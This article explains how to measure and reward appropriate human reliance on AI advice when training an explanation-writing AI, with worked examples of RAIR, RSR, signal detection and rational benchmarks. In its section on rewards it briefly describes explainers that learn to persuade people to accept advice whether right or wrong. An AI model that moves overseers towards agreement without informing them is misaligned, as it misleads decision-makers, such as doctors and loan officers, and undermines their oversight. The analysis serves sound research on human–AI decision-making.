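# Training AI explainers to improve appropriate reliance: measures, rewards and estimation

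## What an explainer is trained for, and two ways to rely wrongly on advice

An AI explainer is an AI system that writes the explanation a person reads next to a piece of AI advice. The advice may come from the same system or a different one. Doctors screening for breast cancer and banks deciding on loans already work with AI advice. Since that advice is sometimes wrong, they need to accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. A developer can train an explainer to improve appropriate reliance by scoring each explanation on what people decide after reading it. The main difficulty is choosing the score, because an explainer can do well on some sensible-looking scores simply by getting people to agree with the AI.

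In an experiment from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), participants read hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or invented by a crowd worker. They then saw an AI's verdict, and about half also saw the words that had most influenced it highlighted in the text. A system could instead explain the verdict in writing, for example that the review is fake because it praises the hotel at length and never describes the room. We call this system the explainer, and the person who reads the explanation and gives the final verdict the overseer.

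Suppose the overseer first judges the review genuine and the AI calls it fake. If the review is fake and the overseer sticks with "genuine", they have rejected right advice, which is under-reliance. If it is genuine and the overseer switches to "fake", they have accepted wrong advice, which is over-reliance. Both are errors on a single case. Some writers use "over-reliance" more broadly. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also applies it to delegating a decision to a system when that decision should not have been delegated.

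Two easily confused quantities matter over many cases. The acceptance level is how often the overseer takes the AI's advice when it differs from the overseer's own answer, and discrimination is how much more often the overseer accepts right advice than wrong advice. Suppose the overseer and the AI disagree on twenty reviews, and the AI is right on ten of them. An overseer who accepts nine of the right verdicts and nine of the wrong ones has an acceptance level of 90% and a discrimination of zero. Accepting advice at the same high rate whether it is right or wrong is called blanket deference. An overseer who accepts seven right verdicts and two wrong ones has an acceptance level of 45% but a discrimination of 50 percentage points.

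Designers can raise the acceptance level without changing discrimination, even by accident. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. When participants could see that the photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed, they followed the advice more. Agreement was unrelated to the quality of the advice, because the researchers had picked the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants got no better at telling the AI's good advice from its bad advice.

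### Four things to pay an explainer for

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a rule gives that output a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make outputs with higher rewards more probable. Nobody has to supply an example answer to imitate. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an explainer this way for people trying to tell AI-written texts from human ones. The explainer wrote eight explanations for each text. A scoring model, fitted to about 21,000 recorded human decisions, estimated how likely a reader of each explanation was to decide correctly. The procedure then adjusted the explainer to favour explanations that scored above the average of the eight. Any feature of an explanation that raises the reward becomes more common, whether or not the designers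 intended it.

To "pay" an explainer for something is to make the reward depend on it. There are four obvious candidates.

- Approval: the overseer rates the explanation, which invites text that reads well whether or not it helps.
- Acceptance: the reward goes up when the overseer takes the advice, which invites persuasion on behalf of wrong advice as much as right.
- Accuracy: the reward goes up when the final decision is right, which, wherever the AI is right more often than the overseer, invites explanations that push acceptance up across the board.
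- The two reliance components: the reward depends on how often an overseer who began wrong switches to right advice (the correct-acceptance rate) and how often one who began right holds out against wrong advice (the correct-rejection rate), which invites any text that moves overseers the right way in both situations, including text that moves them without informing them.

Researchers have tried more than one of these. Shu and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Fukuchi and Yamada that picks whichever combination of explanations should bring the user's decision closest to the AI's, which comes close to rewarding acceptance alone. Shu and colleagues also trained a comparison explainer on approval, using a language model as the judge instead of readers. People who read its explanations got an estimated 51.0% of texts right, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 63.7% for people who read explanations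 from the explainer trained on predicted human decisions. This may be partly because the judge preferred the explanation that hinted at a human author in over 83% of cases even when the text was AI-written. Human approval can also be a poor guide to how much an explanation helps. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Shu and colleagues cite, the design that helped people most got the worst ratings.

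Accuracy is the hardest of the four to fault, since everyone ultimately wants right decisions. But Mishra and colleagues point out that a team's accuracy can rise either because people adopt right advice more often or because they have got better at telling right advice from wrong, and the total doesn't distinguish the two. The same rate of following advice can also produce very different accuracy. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, define reliance as the share of all AI recommendations that people follow, which is close to the acceptance level except that it includes cases where the person already agreed. They then consider an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. The team gets everything right if people override exactly the wrong recommendations,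 but only a third right if every override falls on a right one.

Shu and colleagues rewarded accuracy, but in a setting where there was little for users to defer to. Their explanations only name features to look for and never state a verdict, although, as they concede, the wording can still hint at one. The gap between accuracy and discrimination matters much more when users see an explicit recommendation.

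### From trust to appropriate reliance

Parasuraman and Riley distinguished both errors in 1997, calling too much reliance on automation "misuse" and too little "disuse". Yet according to Schemmer and colleagues, research on AI advice spent years trying to increase trust, utilisation, compliance or acceptance. In practice, each of these meant getting people to follow more of the advice.

They give three reasons why that goal stopped making sense. First, AI systems moved on to harder tasks, where they make more errors and worse ones, and a person who accepts all their advice accepts those errors too. Second, the interests behind the advice changed. A hospital that builds an adviser for its own doctors benefits if they can tell good advice from bad, whereas a financial adviser on commission gains nothing from a client who can. Third, people and AI systems increasingly fail on different cases,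 so a team can do better than either member alone, which is called complementary team performance. A person who accepts everything can't achieve this, because they can never do better than the AI alone.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action, and the two do not always go together, so a trust questionnaire would make a poor reward. The interest in trust is understandable, because much of the automation literature treats reliance as a consequence of trust, a view that *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) traces through work from the 1980s to the 2000s. But someone may distrust a bank's adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option available. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) collects experimental evidence that trust and reliance can differ. In one study, reliance rose under complexity and uncertainty while trust stayed the same. In another, radiologists thought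 less of identical advice when it carried an AI label but relied on it just as much.

Researchers disagree about what "appropriate" reliance should mean. Some automation researchers judge it by overall performance, so if a machine is right 99% of the time and the operator 50%, they think the operator should always follow the machine. Schemmer and colleagues accept this conclusion only where the machine's errors are random, with no pattern a person could learn to spot. Where some errors are systematic, an overseer can in principle catch them case by case, and always following the machine gives up that chance. Their view seems right, and it also implies that no honest explanation will help an overseer reject a wrong verdict if nothing about the verdict shows anyone that it is wrong.

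In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a closely related distinction between reliance, defined as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and the person's ability to tell informative signals from uninformative ones. They then calculate how much a team loses through each, relative to the payoff that a fully rational decision-maker would expect on the same task. An overseer can lose by following the AI too often or too seldom overall, or by following it at a sensible rate but on the wrong occasions.

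### Asking before the advice, or only after

Computing either reliance component requires knowing what the overseer would have answered without the advice. Most experimenters ask the person directly. In the sequential set-up, the person answers, sees the advice, and answers again. This set-up comes from research on human advisers, and psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. In a typical trial, from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the participant reads a profile of someone, makes a yes-or-no prediction about them, and rates their own confidence on a seven-point scale. The AI's prediction then appears with a plain-language explanation, and the participant has to pick out the features it highlighted to show they read it. They then make the prediction and rate their confidence again.

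Comparing an overseer's first and final answers shows who changed their answer and in which direction, but only when the first answer and the advice differ. If an overseer thought a hotel review was fake, the AI said it was fake, and the overseer's final answer was fake, we can't tell whether the advice had any effect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore treats reliance as impossible to infer whenever the first answer and the advice match.

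In the concurrent set-up, which many real tools use, the person sees the advice from the start and answers once. A researcher can still count how often people agree with right and with wrong advice, but cannot tell whether a person who agreed with wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it.

The choice also changes behaviour. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to whatever judgement came first, and each set-up puts a different judgement first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two set-ups with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start and marked 71% of the flagged findings as present. The other eight recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing the flags and marked 65%. On the findings where the true answer was least in dispute, the radiologists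 who saw the flags from the start were slightly more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). This looks more like a higher acceptance level than better judgement. The radiologists who recorded their own diagnoses first revised only about 5% of those on which they and the AI differed.

The sample of nineteen people was small, and the gap between 71% and 65% was significant only at the lenient threshold the researchers had chosen. The earlier comparisons they review had mixed results. Buçinca and colleagues found less reliance on wrong advice when people answered first, but another experiment found no anchoring and no difference in performance.

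Other work does suggest that people's first answers influence their final ones to some extent. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants who were initially more confident were less likely to adopt the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58, adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right). This analysis was exploratory and included only 27 people. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' estimates, the pathologists gave their own first assessment slightly more weight than the AI's, and the AI influenced them more under time pressure.

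This is a problem for training an explainer, because a low correct-acceptance rate in a sequential experiment may result from poor explanations or from people's reluctance to take back an answer they have just given. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this reluctance affected their own results. Without explanations, participants who began with a wrong answer and then got right advice switched only about 30% of the time. They call the sequential measure an approximation of real behaviour, and suggest as an alternative that researchers fit a model to people who did the task unaided and use its predictions in place of the first answer. Participants would then not have to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, but their first answers would be predicted rather than observed. An explainer trained on overseers who answer first may well behave differently with overseers who see the advice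 straight away.

### How researchers measure reliance now

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched the literature from 2018 to 2025 and found 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's behavior. Twenty used a sequential set-up and four used a concurrent one; some used both. Twenty recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

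The 22 studies use three different definitions. Ten take what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice and the truth, without considering the person's first answer. Ten take the appropriateness view, which is built on the two reliance components, published as relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Two take a "dominance" view, based on whether the technology's influence over the person did good or harm. The same case can be classified differently under these views. Suppose the overseer believes a fake review is genuine, the AI agrees, and the overseer stays with "genuine". This is over-reliance on the traditional view, but it doesn't count on the appropriateness view because the advice didn't change the overseer's answer.

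| What the study reports | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Correct-acceptance rate (RAIR) | 10 |
| Correct-rejection rate (RSR) | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| How often people agree with the AI | 8 |
| How often people switch to the AI's answer | 8 |

Accuracy is still the most common measure, although it cannot separate following advice in general from telling right advice from wrong. Five studies report over-reliance but not under-reliance, so an intervention that only made people suspicious of all advice would look successful in them. The review's text defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in its appendix counts only people who began with the right answer and switched to a wrong one. It then divides that count by all initial disagreements with the AI, including those in which the AI was right. Measured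 over-reliance therefore falls whenever the AI gives right advice more often, even if overseers respond to wrong advice exactly as before.

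## How to compute correct acceptance and correct rejection

Schemmer and colleagues separate cases where the AI's advice is right from cases where it is wrong, and give each group its own denominator. This avoids the mistake of using a denominator that makes the over-reliance figure fall whenever the AI improves. For every case, their method needs the overseer's first answer, the AI's advice, the overseer's final answer and the correct answer.

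The correct-acceptance rate, published as relative AI reliance (RAIR), covers the cases in which the overseer began wrong and the AI was right:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases with first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right}}{\text{cases with first answer wrong, advice right}}$$

The correct-rejection rate, published as relative self-reliance (RSR), covers the cases in which the overseer began right and the AI was wrong:

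$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases with first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right}}{\text{cases with first answer right, advice wrong}}$$

Both measures range from 0 to 1. Schemmer and colleagues report them as a pair and don't expect anyone to reach 1 on both, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could spot.

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The two formulas use the four in which the overseer's first answer differs from the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the two agree. If the overseer keeps the shared answer, nobody can tell whose judgement they relied on. If the overseer drops it, they have followed neither the AI nor their first judgement, and Schemmer and colleagues count that as collaboration, which they set aside.

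The second reason is weaker when an explanation is under test. Suppose the overseer and the AI both think a genuine hotel review is fake. The AI explains that the review never describes the room. The overseer rereads the review, finds the room described in the second paragraph, and switches to "genuine". Exposing this mistake is about the most useful thing the explanation could do, but it changes neither rate. The dominance view of reliance does count this case, which Raees and Papangelis list there as "beneficial under-reliance".

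### One thousand decisions

Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 reviews. The AI is right on 90% of them, and the overseer's first answer is right on 70%. Their errors are independent, so multiplying the percentages gives the number of cases in each row below. The overseer's final answers are invented for the example.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
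| Right | Right | 630 | 630 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 270 | 162 | 108 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The table assumes that the overseer always keeps their answer when the AI gives the same one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption in its model of how people take AI advice.

The correct-acceptance rate is 162/270, or 0.60, and the correct-rejection rate is 49/70, or 0.70. The balanced score is their sum minus one, or 0.30. This equals discrimination, since the overseer accepts 60% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice (0.60 − 0.30). An overseer who accepts 90% of advice whether it is right or wrong scores 0.90 + 0.10 − 1 = 0, and one who ignores the AI altogether scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

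Older measures use the same table differently. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for several of them:

- The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. Here it is (630 + 162 + 21 + 30)/1,000, or 84.3%.
- The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the overseer moves to the AI's answer, (162 + 21)/340, or 53.8%. This is the acceptance level under another name.
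- Accuracy with initial disagreement is the share of those 340 cases that end in a right answer, (162 + 49)/340, or 62.1%.

The agreement fraction is high mostly because the overseer and the AI agreed to begin with. The switch fraction avoids that problem but pools right and wrong advice, so it depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI were right on only 70% of reviews, there would be 210 disagreements where it was right and 210 where it was wrong. An overseer whose rates of switching to right and to wrong advice were unchanged would switch in 126 of the first group and 63 of the second, and the switch fraction would drop to 45%.

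The pooling can hide large differences in correct rejection, as data from He and colleagues show. They gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions with AI advice, then asked them how many they thought they had got right. People who had underestimated their score and people who had judged it accurately had similar switch fractions (0.50 and 0.53), but their correct-rejection rates were 0.67 and 0.41.

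When the overseer and the AI disagree on a question with two options, exactly one of them is right, but with more options both can be wrong. The switch fraction and the accuracy with initial disagreement include disagreements where both are wrong, while the two reliance rates exclude them.

Final accuracy is (630 + 162 + 49)/1,000, or 84.1%. That is well above the overseer's unaided 70% and well below the AI's 90%. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the phrase "appropriate reliance" for teams that beat both members working alone, so this overseer doesn't qualify. They give a condition for reaching that state. The AI errors that the overseer catches must outnumber the right verdicts that the overseer throws away:

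$$\text{RSR} \times 70 > (1 - \text{RAIR}) \times 270$$

The left side is 49 and the right side is 108. With the correct-rejection rate held at 0.70, the correct-acceptance rate would have to exceed 0.82 for the overseer to improve on the AI alone. Even an overseer who caught every wrong verdict would need a correct-acceptance rate above 0.74.

But the published condition only ensures that the team beats the AI. For the team to also beat the overseer working alone, the gains from accepting right advice must exceed the losses from accepting wrong advice. In the table they do, by 162 to 21. When the overseer is stronger than the AI, this second requirement is the harder one to meet, and a team could satisfy the published condition while doing worse than the overseer alone.

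### When the overseer sees the advice from the start

Suppose the same overseer works in the concurrent set-up, giving no first answer, and the 1,000 final answers are the same. The overseer agrees with right advice in 630 + 162 of 900 cases (88%) and rejects wrong advice in 49 of 100 (49%). In the sequential set-up, the figures for the same behaviour were 60% and 70%.

The overseer's own skill accounts for the difference. Write p for the share of cases the overseer would get right unaided, here 0.70. Then:

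$$\text{right advice accepted} = p + (1-p) \times \text{RAIR}$$

$$\text{wrong advice rejected} = p \times \text{RSR}$$

The 630 cases in which the overseer needed no advice raise the concurrent acceptance figure, and the 30 in which the overseer would have been wrong anyway lower the concurrent rejection figure. Two groups of overseers who respond to advice identically will therefore get different concurrent figures if one group is better at the task.

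This makes it risky to add the concurrent figures as if they were the reliance components. For the overseer in the table, 0.88 + 0.49 − 1 gives 0.37. An overseer who never looks at the AI and is right 70% of the time would agree with 70% of right advice and disagree with 70% of wrong advice, which gives 0.40. So under the concurrent version, someone who ignores the AI and gets 70% of reviews right scores higher than someone who uses it and gets 84.1% right.

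The sequential rates are the right choice for measuring how the advice or its explanation affected the overseer. Schemmer and colleagues add an ethical reason for separating mistakes that the AI's advice led someone to make from those they would have made alone. To measure how many of the AI's wrong verdicts end in a wrong final decision, the concurrent figures are the right choice. Here, 51 of 100 do, and a hospital that read the correct-rejection rate of 0.70 as a 30% failure rate would badly underestimate that. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) makes much the same distinction between how a person used the AI, which RAIR and RSR describe, and whether the final decision stayed sound when the AI was wrong.

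The concurrent set-up is also better when the real tool shows its advice at once, because asking people for a first answer changes how they behave. A control group can then partly make up for the missing first answers. If similar people judge the same reviews unaided and get 70% right, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, the two equations can be solved for correct acceptance, (0.88 − 0.70)/0.30 = 0.60, and correct rejection, 0.49/0.70 = 0.70. This works only for group averages. It also assumes that people don't abandon answers they share with the AI and that seeing the advice first doesn't change their own judgement. The second assumption is doubtful, given the evidence on anchoring.

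### Telling ability from willingness

An overseer may accept little right advice because they can't tell it from wrong advice, or because they are reluctant to accept any advice. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It models an observer who has to decide whether a faint signal is present in noise, and who says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Berger and colleagues, following Langer and colleagues, treat right advice as the signal. The overseer finds each piece of advice that contradicts their own judgment more or less believable, and accepts it if its believability passes their threshold. Right advice tends to be more believable than wrong advice, but some wrong advice is more believable than some right advice.

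Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average believability of right and wrong verdicts, measured in units of their spread. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the overseer leans towards rejecting advice, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the usual formulas:

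$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

H is the hit rate, here the correct-acceptance rate of 0.60. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of wrong advice accepted. It equals one minus the correct-rejection rate, or 0.30. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.30) is −0.524. These values give a d′ of about 0.78 and a c of about 0.14. The overseer has some ability to tell right advice from wrong and is slightly reluctant to take advice.

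For the same overseer, the concurrent figures are H = 0.88 and F = 0.51, which give d′ = 1.15 and c = −0.60. The overseer now seems much more discerning and strongly inclined to accept. Most of this d′ again reflects the overseer's own skill, since someone who ignored the AI completely would have a concurrent d′ of 1.05.

Real overseers seem more reluctant to adopt advice than the one in the table. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When advice contradicted people's judgement, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63.

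Unlike the balanced score, d′ should stay the same when only the overseer's willingness to accept advice changes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how to find the best threshold from how common signals are, how sensitive the observer is, and how bad each kind of error is. In the table, the AI is right in 270 of the 340 disagreements. If both kinds of error are equally bad, an overseer with a d′ of 0.78 does best by accepting almost everything, about 98% of right advice and 91% of wrong advice. Accuracy then rises from 84.1% to 90.2%, but the balanced score falls from 0.30 to 0.07, even though the overseer's ability hasn't changed.

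So the balanced score and accuracy can move sharply in opposite directions. The balanced score gives the 70 cases of wrong advice the same total weight as the 270 cases of right advice, so accepting a piece of wrong advice counts nearly four times as much as rejecting a piece of right advice. That weighting may suit a hospital where following bad advice does far more harm than overruling good advice. When the two errors are equally harmful, it penalises people for sensibly relying on an AI that is much more accurate than they are. One of Berger and colleagues' datasets, on spotting fake hotel reviews, comes close to this situation. The AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, and people would have done better simply by accepting more advice.

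The formulas for d′ and c assume that believability follows two bell curves of equal spread, which two rates alone can't confirm. Berger and colleagues checked their model by comparing AI advice with a procedure in which a second person breaks the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagree. The model correctly identified the more accurate procedure in 37 of 41 comparisons. But it took its hit and false-alarm rates from the same datasets, so this result mostly confirms the accounting and provides little evidence about the bell curves. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses an alternative called A′, which doesn't assume bell curves and runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination. The overseer in the table has an A′ of about 0.73.

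### What a rational overseer would have done

None of these measures shows how well anyone could have done on the same cases. To address this, Guo, Wu and colleagues split the overseer into two roles in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. One makes the first judgement, and the other chooses between that judgement and the AI's. They compare the real chooser with an ideal one who knows how often each source is right in each kind of case and picks the one that is right more often.

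The calculation needs a payoff, and the simplest is one point for each right answer. It also depends on what can be learned from each case about whether the AI is right, which the table above doesn't show. Suppose that 40 of the AI's 70 mistakes in cases of disagreement involve sarcastic reviews, which the AI always misreads, and that none of the other disagreements do. Suppose also that the remaining 30 mistakes are indistinguishable from the 270 cases in which the AI is right.

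The framework then has four quantities.

- The rational baseline is the score from always following whichever source is better overall. Here that is the AI, at 90.0%.
- The rational benchmark is the ideal chooser's score with the cases in view. The ideal chooser keeps the first answer on the 40 sarcastic reviews and takes the AI's on the other 300, and gets 630 + 40 + 270 right, or 94.0%.
- The mis-reliant rational benchmark is the best score possible at the acceptance level people actually showed. An ideal chooser limited to 183 acceptances would use them all on reviews without sarcasm, where the AI is right nine times in ten, and would score 84.6%.
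- Behavioural performance is what the real overseer scored, 84.1%.

The reliance loss, which comes from accepting advice too often or too rarely, is the gap between the two benchmarks, 9.4 percentage points. The discrimination loss, which comes from accepting advice on the wrong occasions, is the gap between the restricted benchmark and the real score, 0.5 points. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest gain that combining the two sources could give over the better source alone. That gain is 4.0 points here, which gives 2.34 for the reliance loss and 0.14 for the discrimination loss.

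Guo and colleagues also define over-reliance and under-reliance differently, by the overall acceptance level. The ideal chooser accepts the AI's answer in 300 of 340 disagreements (88%), while the real overseer accepts it in 54%, so the real overseer under-relies. The 21 wrong verdicts that the overseer accepted don't count as over-reliance.

If the assumption about sarcasm is right, a designer should get this overseer to accept more. Neither reliance rate would lead directly to that conclusion, since a low correct-acceptance rate doesn't show whether the overseer could have recognised the missed verdicts as right. Measuring losses in payoffs also prevents overreaction. If the overseer and the AI were both guessing, every acceptance level would score about the same, so even a large departure from the "best" level would barely lower the payoff.

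### Bad luck and bad judgement

Guo and colleagues object to any measure that grades a decision by whether the advice later proved right. In the example, the ideal chooser accepts 30 wrong verdicts because nothing distinguishes them from 270 right ones. Accepting them was the best decision available, but the correct-rejection rate counts all 30 as over-reliance. This gives the ideal chooser a correct-rejection rate of 40/70, or 0.57, which is worse than the real overseer's 0.70. Fok and Weld, whom Guo and colleagues cite, call reliance judged this way "outcome-graded" and prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on the expected performance of the person and the AI.

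Grading by outcome can also produce contradictory diagnoses. Suppose an overseer accepts 265 of the AI's 270 right verdicts and 66 of its 70 wrong ones. By the usual count they over-relied 66 times and under-relied 5 times, so a designer would try to make them more sceptical. But they got one fewer case right than the AI alone, so they would have done better by accepting everything. Guo and colleagues say that in published studies, some teams score below the AI yet lose most of their points by accepting wrong advice.

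They also object that right-or-wrong grading treats all mistakes alike. Following the AI is a small misjudgement when it and the overseer were about equally likely to be right, and a serious one when the overseer was far more likely to be right, but each counts as one error in the two reliance rates.

Considering both rates together partly addresses these problems, because the pair is less misleading than either rate alone. The ideal chooser's correct-acceptance rate of 1.00 gives it a balanced score of 0.57, far above the real overseer's 0.30. But this only helps when the cases contain a good deal of information. In the signal detection example, the overseer could barely tell right advice from wrong, and the most accurate policy had almost the worst balanced score.

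Researchers mostly use correct acceptance and correct rejection rates to compare explanations on the same cases. Both groups of overseers then face the same undetectable mistakes, so a difference in their rates can't come from one group getting more of them. The difference can still come from an explanation that makes people accept more advice, both correct and incorrect, and whether that is a fault depends on how good the AI is.

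The best argument for RAIR and RSR is that they can be counted from observed decisions, while the rational benchmark has to be estimated. The estimate is difficult with text because no two reviews are the same, so nobody can look up how often the AI is right on reviews exactly like a given one. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate bounds. The upper bound assumes an ideal chooser could have known the outcome of each case. The lower bound groups similar cases and uses held-out data to check that the groups aren't too fine. In the table, the upper bound on the benchmark is 97.0%, with every disagreement resolved correctly. At the observed acceptance level, the upper bound is 88.3%, so the discrimination loss is 4.2 points, compared with 0.5 under the sarcasm assumption. The reliance loss barely changes, at 8.7 points. How much of the problem is poor discrimination therefore depends heavily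 on what we assume the overseer could have noticed.

Guo and colleagues treat an explanation as only reworking the case and the advice, adding nothing an ideal chooser didn't already have. That is a fair description of highlighted words. But an explainer that writes prose may bring in a fact from outside the case, for instance that the hotel closed a year before the date of the review. People can then spot an AI mistake that nobody could have spotted from the case alone, so the benchmark should rise. Grading by outcome gives the explainer credit for this, but a benchmark calculated from the case alone does not.

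It is sensible to use the two rates alongside Guo and colleagues' framework. The rates are better for comparing explanations, because they rest on observed decisions and few assumptions. The framework is better for finding out whether there was any room to improve, and whether the larger problem was how often the overseer accepted the AI's output or which outputs they accepted.

### What each measure needs and leaves out

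All of these measures assume that the advice is a single verdict, either right or wrong. For numerical estimates, a common alternative is the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves from their own number towards the AI's. Conversations are harder to score because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a language model may argue for both options or recommend neither, and a person may accept its argument but still reject its conclusion. To compute the correct-acceptance rate, a researcher has to choose tasks where this doesn't happen or require each conversation to produce a single verdict.

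The measures also don't account for whether the explanation was sound. If an AI gives right advice for a wrong reason and that reason persuades the overseer, the decision still counts as a correct acceptance. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension by Morrison and colleagues that scores the correctness of the explanation and the advice separately.

The values below are for the 1,000 decisions. They are exact for this example, but in a real experiment with few cases they would have sampling error. The last row still depends on the assumption about sarcastic reviews.

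| Measure | Value | Data needed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 84.3% | Advice, final answer | Whether the advice was right, and whether the overseer agreed already |
| Switch fraction (acceptance level) | 53.8% | First answer, advice, final answer | Whether the advice was right |
| Final accuracy | 84.1% | Final answer, truth | Whether a gain came from more acceptance or better discrimination |
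| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 62.1% | First answer, advice, final answer, truth | Which of the two errors the overseer made |
| RAIR and RSR | 0.60 and 0.70 | First answer, advice, final answer, truth | Cases of initial agreement, and whether wrong advice was recognisable as wrong |
| Balanced score | 0.30 | As for RAIR and RSR | How common right and wrong advice are, and what each error costs |
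| Concurrent acceptance and rejection | 88% and 49% | Advice, final answer, truth | Whether the advice changed the overseer's answer |
| d′ and c | 0.78 and 0.14 | RAIR and RSR, plus the assumption of two equal bell curves | What each error costs, and how well anyone could have done |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | 9.4 and 0.5 points | First answer, advice, final answer, truth, payoffs, and the content of each case | Information that the explanation adds to the case |

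## What explanations have done to each component in experiments

An explainer trained on reliance has to do better than ordinary explanations, which nobody has optimised for their effect on decisions. Experiments so far suggest that this should be fairly easy, because people who see ordinary explanations accept more correct advice but often accept a little more wrong advice too.

Results vary even for a single kind of explanation. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies of feature importance explanations, which mark the parts of the input that most influenced the AI's output. These explanations improved appropriate reliance in two studies, reduced it in two and had no effect in one. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further.

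### Highlighted words on hotel reviews

The hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues gives the clearest evidence, because they recorded first answers and reported both rates. Their AI was a support vector machine, an older kind of text classifier. It was right on 86% of reviews, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews each participant judged so that the AI had got eight right and eight wrong, evenly split between genuine and fake. They didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was. Participants got feedback on two practice reviews but none after that, and earned 12 cents for each right answer.

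One group of 100 people saw only the AI's verdict. A second group of 99 also saw highlighted words, chosen by LIME, a tool that estimates how strongly each word pushed the AI towards "genuine" or "fake".

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-acceptance rate (RAIR) | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| Correct-rejection rate (RSR) | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Balanced score | 0.015 | 0.083 |
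| First answers right | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Final answers right | 53.94% | 56.30% |

The balanced scores, calculated here from the two published rates, cast doubt on Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation that people in the first group could recognise wrong advice and rely on themselves. They base this on the group's correct-rejection rate of 72%, but the same people also rejected 70% of right advice. The group rejected most advice of either kind and was barely better than chance at telling right advice from wrong. In signal detection terms, the group averages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.04 and a criterion (c) of about 0.56.

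With highlighted words, d′ comes to about 0.23 and c to about 0.40. On these figures, people became more willing to take advice and slightly better at choosing which advice to take. Schemmer and colleagues similarly argue that the highlights can't simply have made people accept more advice, since correct rejection would then have fallen significantly, and it didn't (p = 0.54).

The non-significant result is too weak to support this argument. Dividing the fall of 2.4 points by its reported t statistic gives a standard error of about 4 points, so the 95% range for the true change runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5. A fall of 10 points would cancel the whole gain in correct acceptance. In a footnote, the same team mentions signs of a lower correct-rejection rate in an earlier pretest.

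The gain of about 7 points in the balanced score is also uncertain. If the errors in the two rates are independent, its standard error is about 6 points, so the data are compatible with no improvement in discrimination. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller, because people who accept a lot of advice tend to score high on one rate and low on the other. But the correlation between the two rates would have to be as strong as about −0.7 for the gain to reach the usual threshold of significance.

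Changes in accuracy give some independent evidence to suggest that highlights improved discrimination. The AI was right only half the time, slightly less often than people were, so accepting more advice indiscriminately could not have raised their accuracy. Yet people who saw highlights gained 2.45 points between first and final answers, while the others lost 1.56, a significant difference (p = 0.02). However, 1.65 of those 4 points come from the first answers, which the highlight group happened to get wrong more often before seeing any advice on the review in question. The two groups' final answers did not differ significantly in accuracy, and neither group was reliably more accurate than people working alone.

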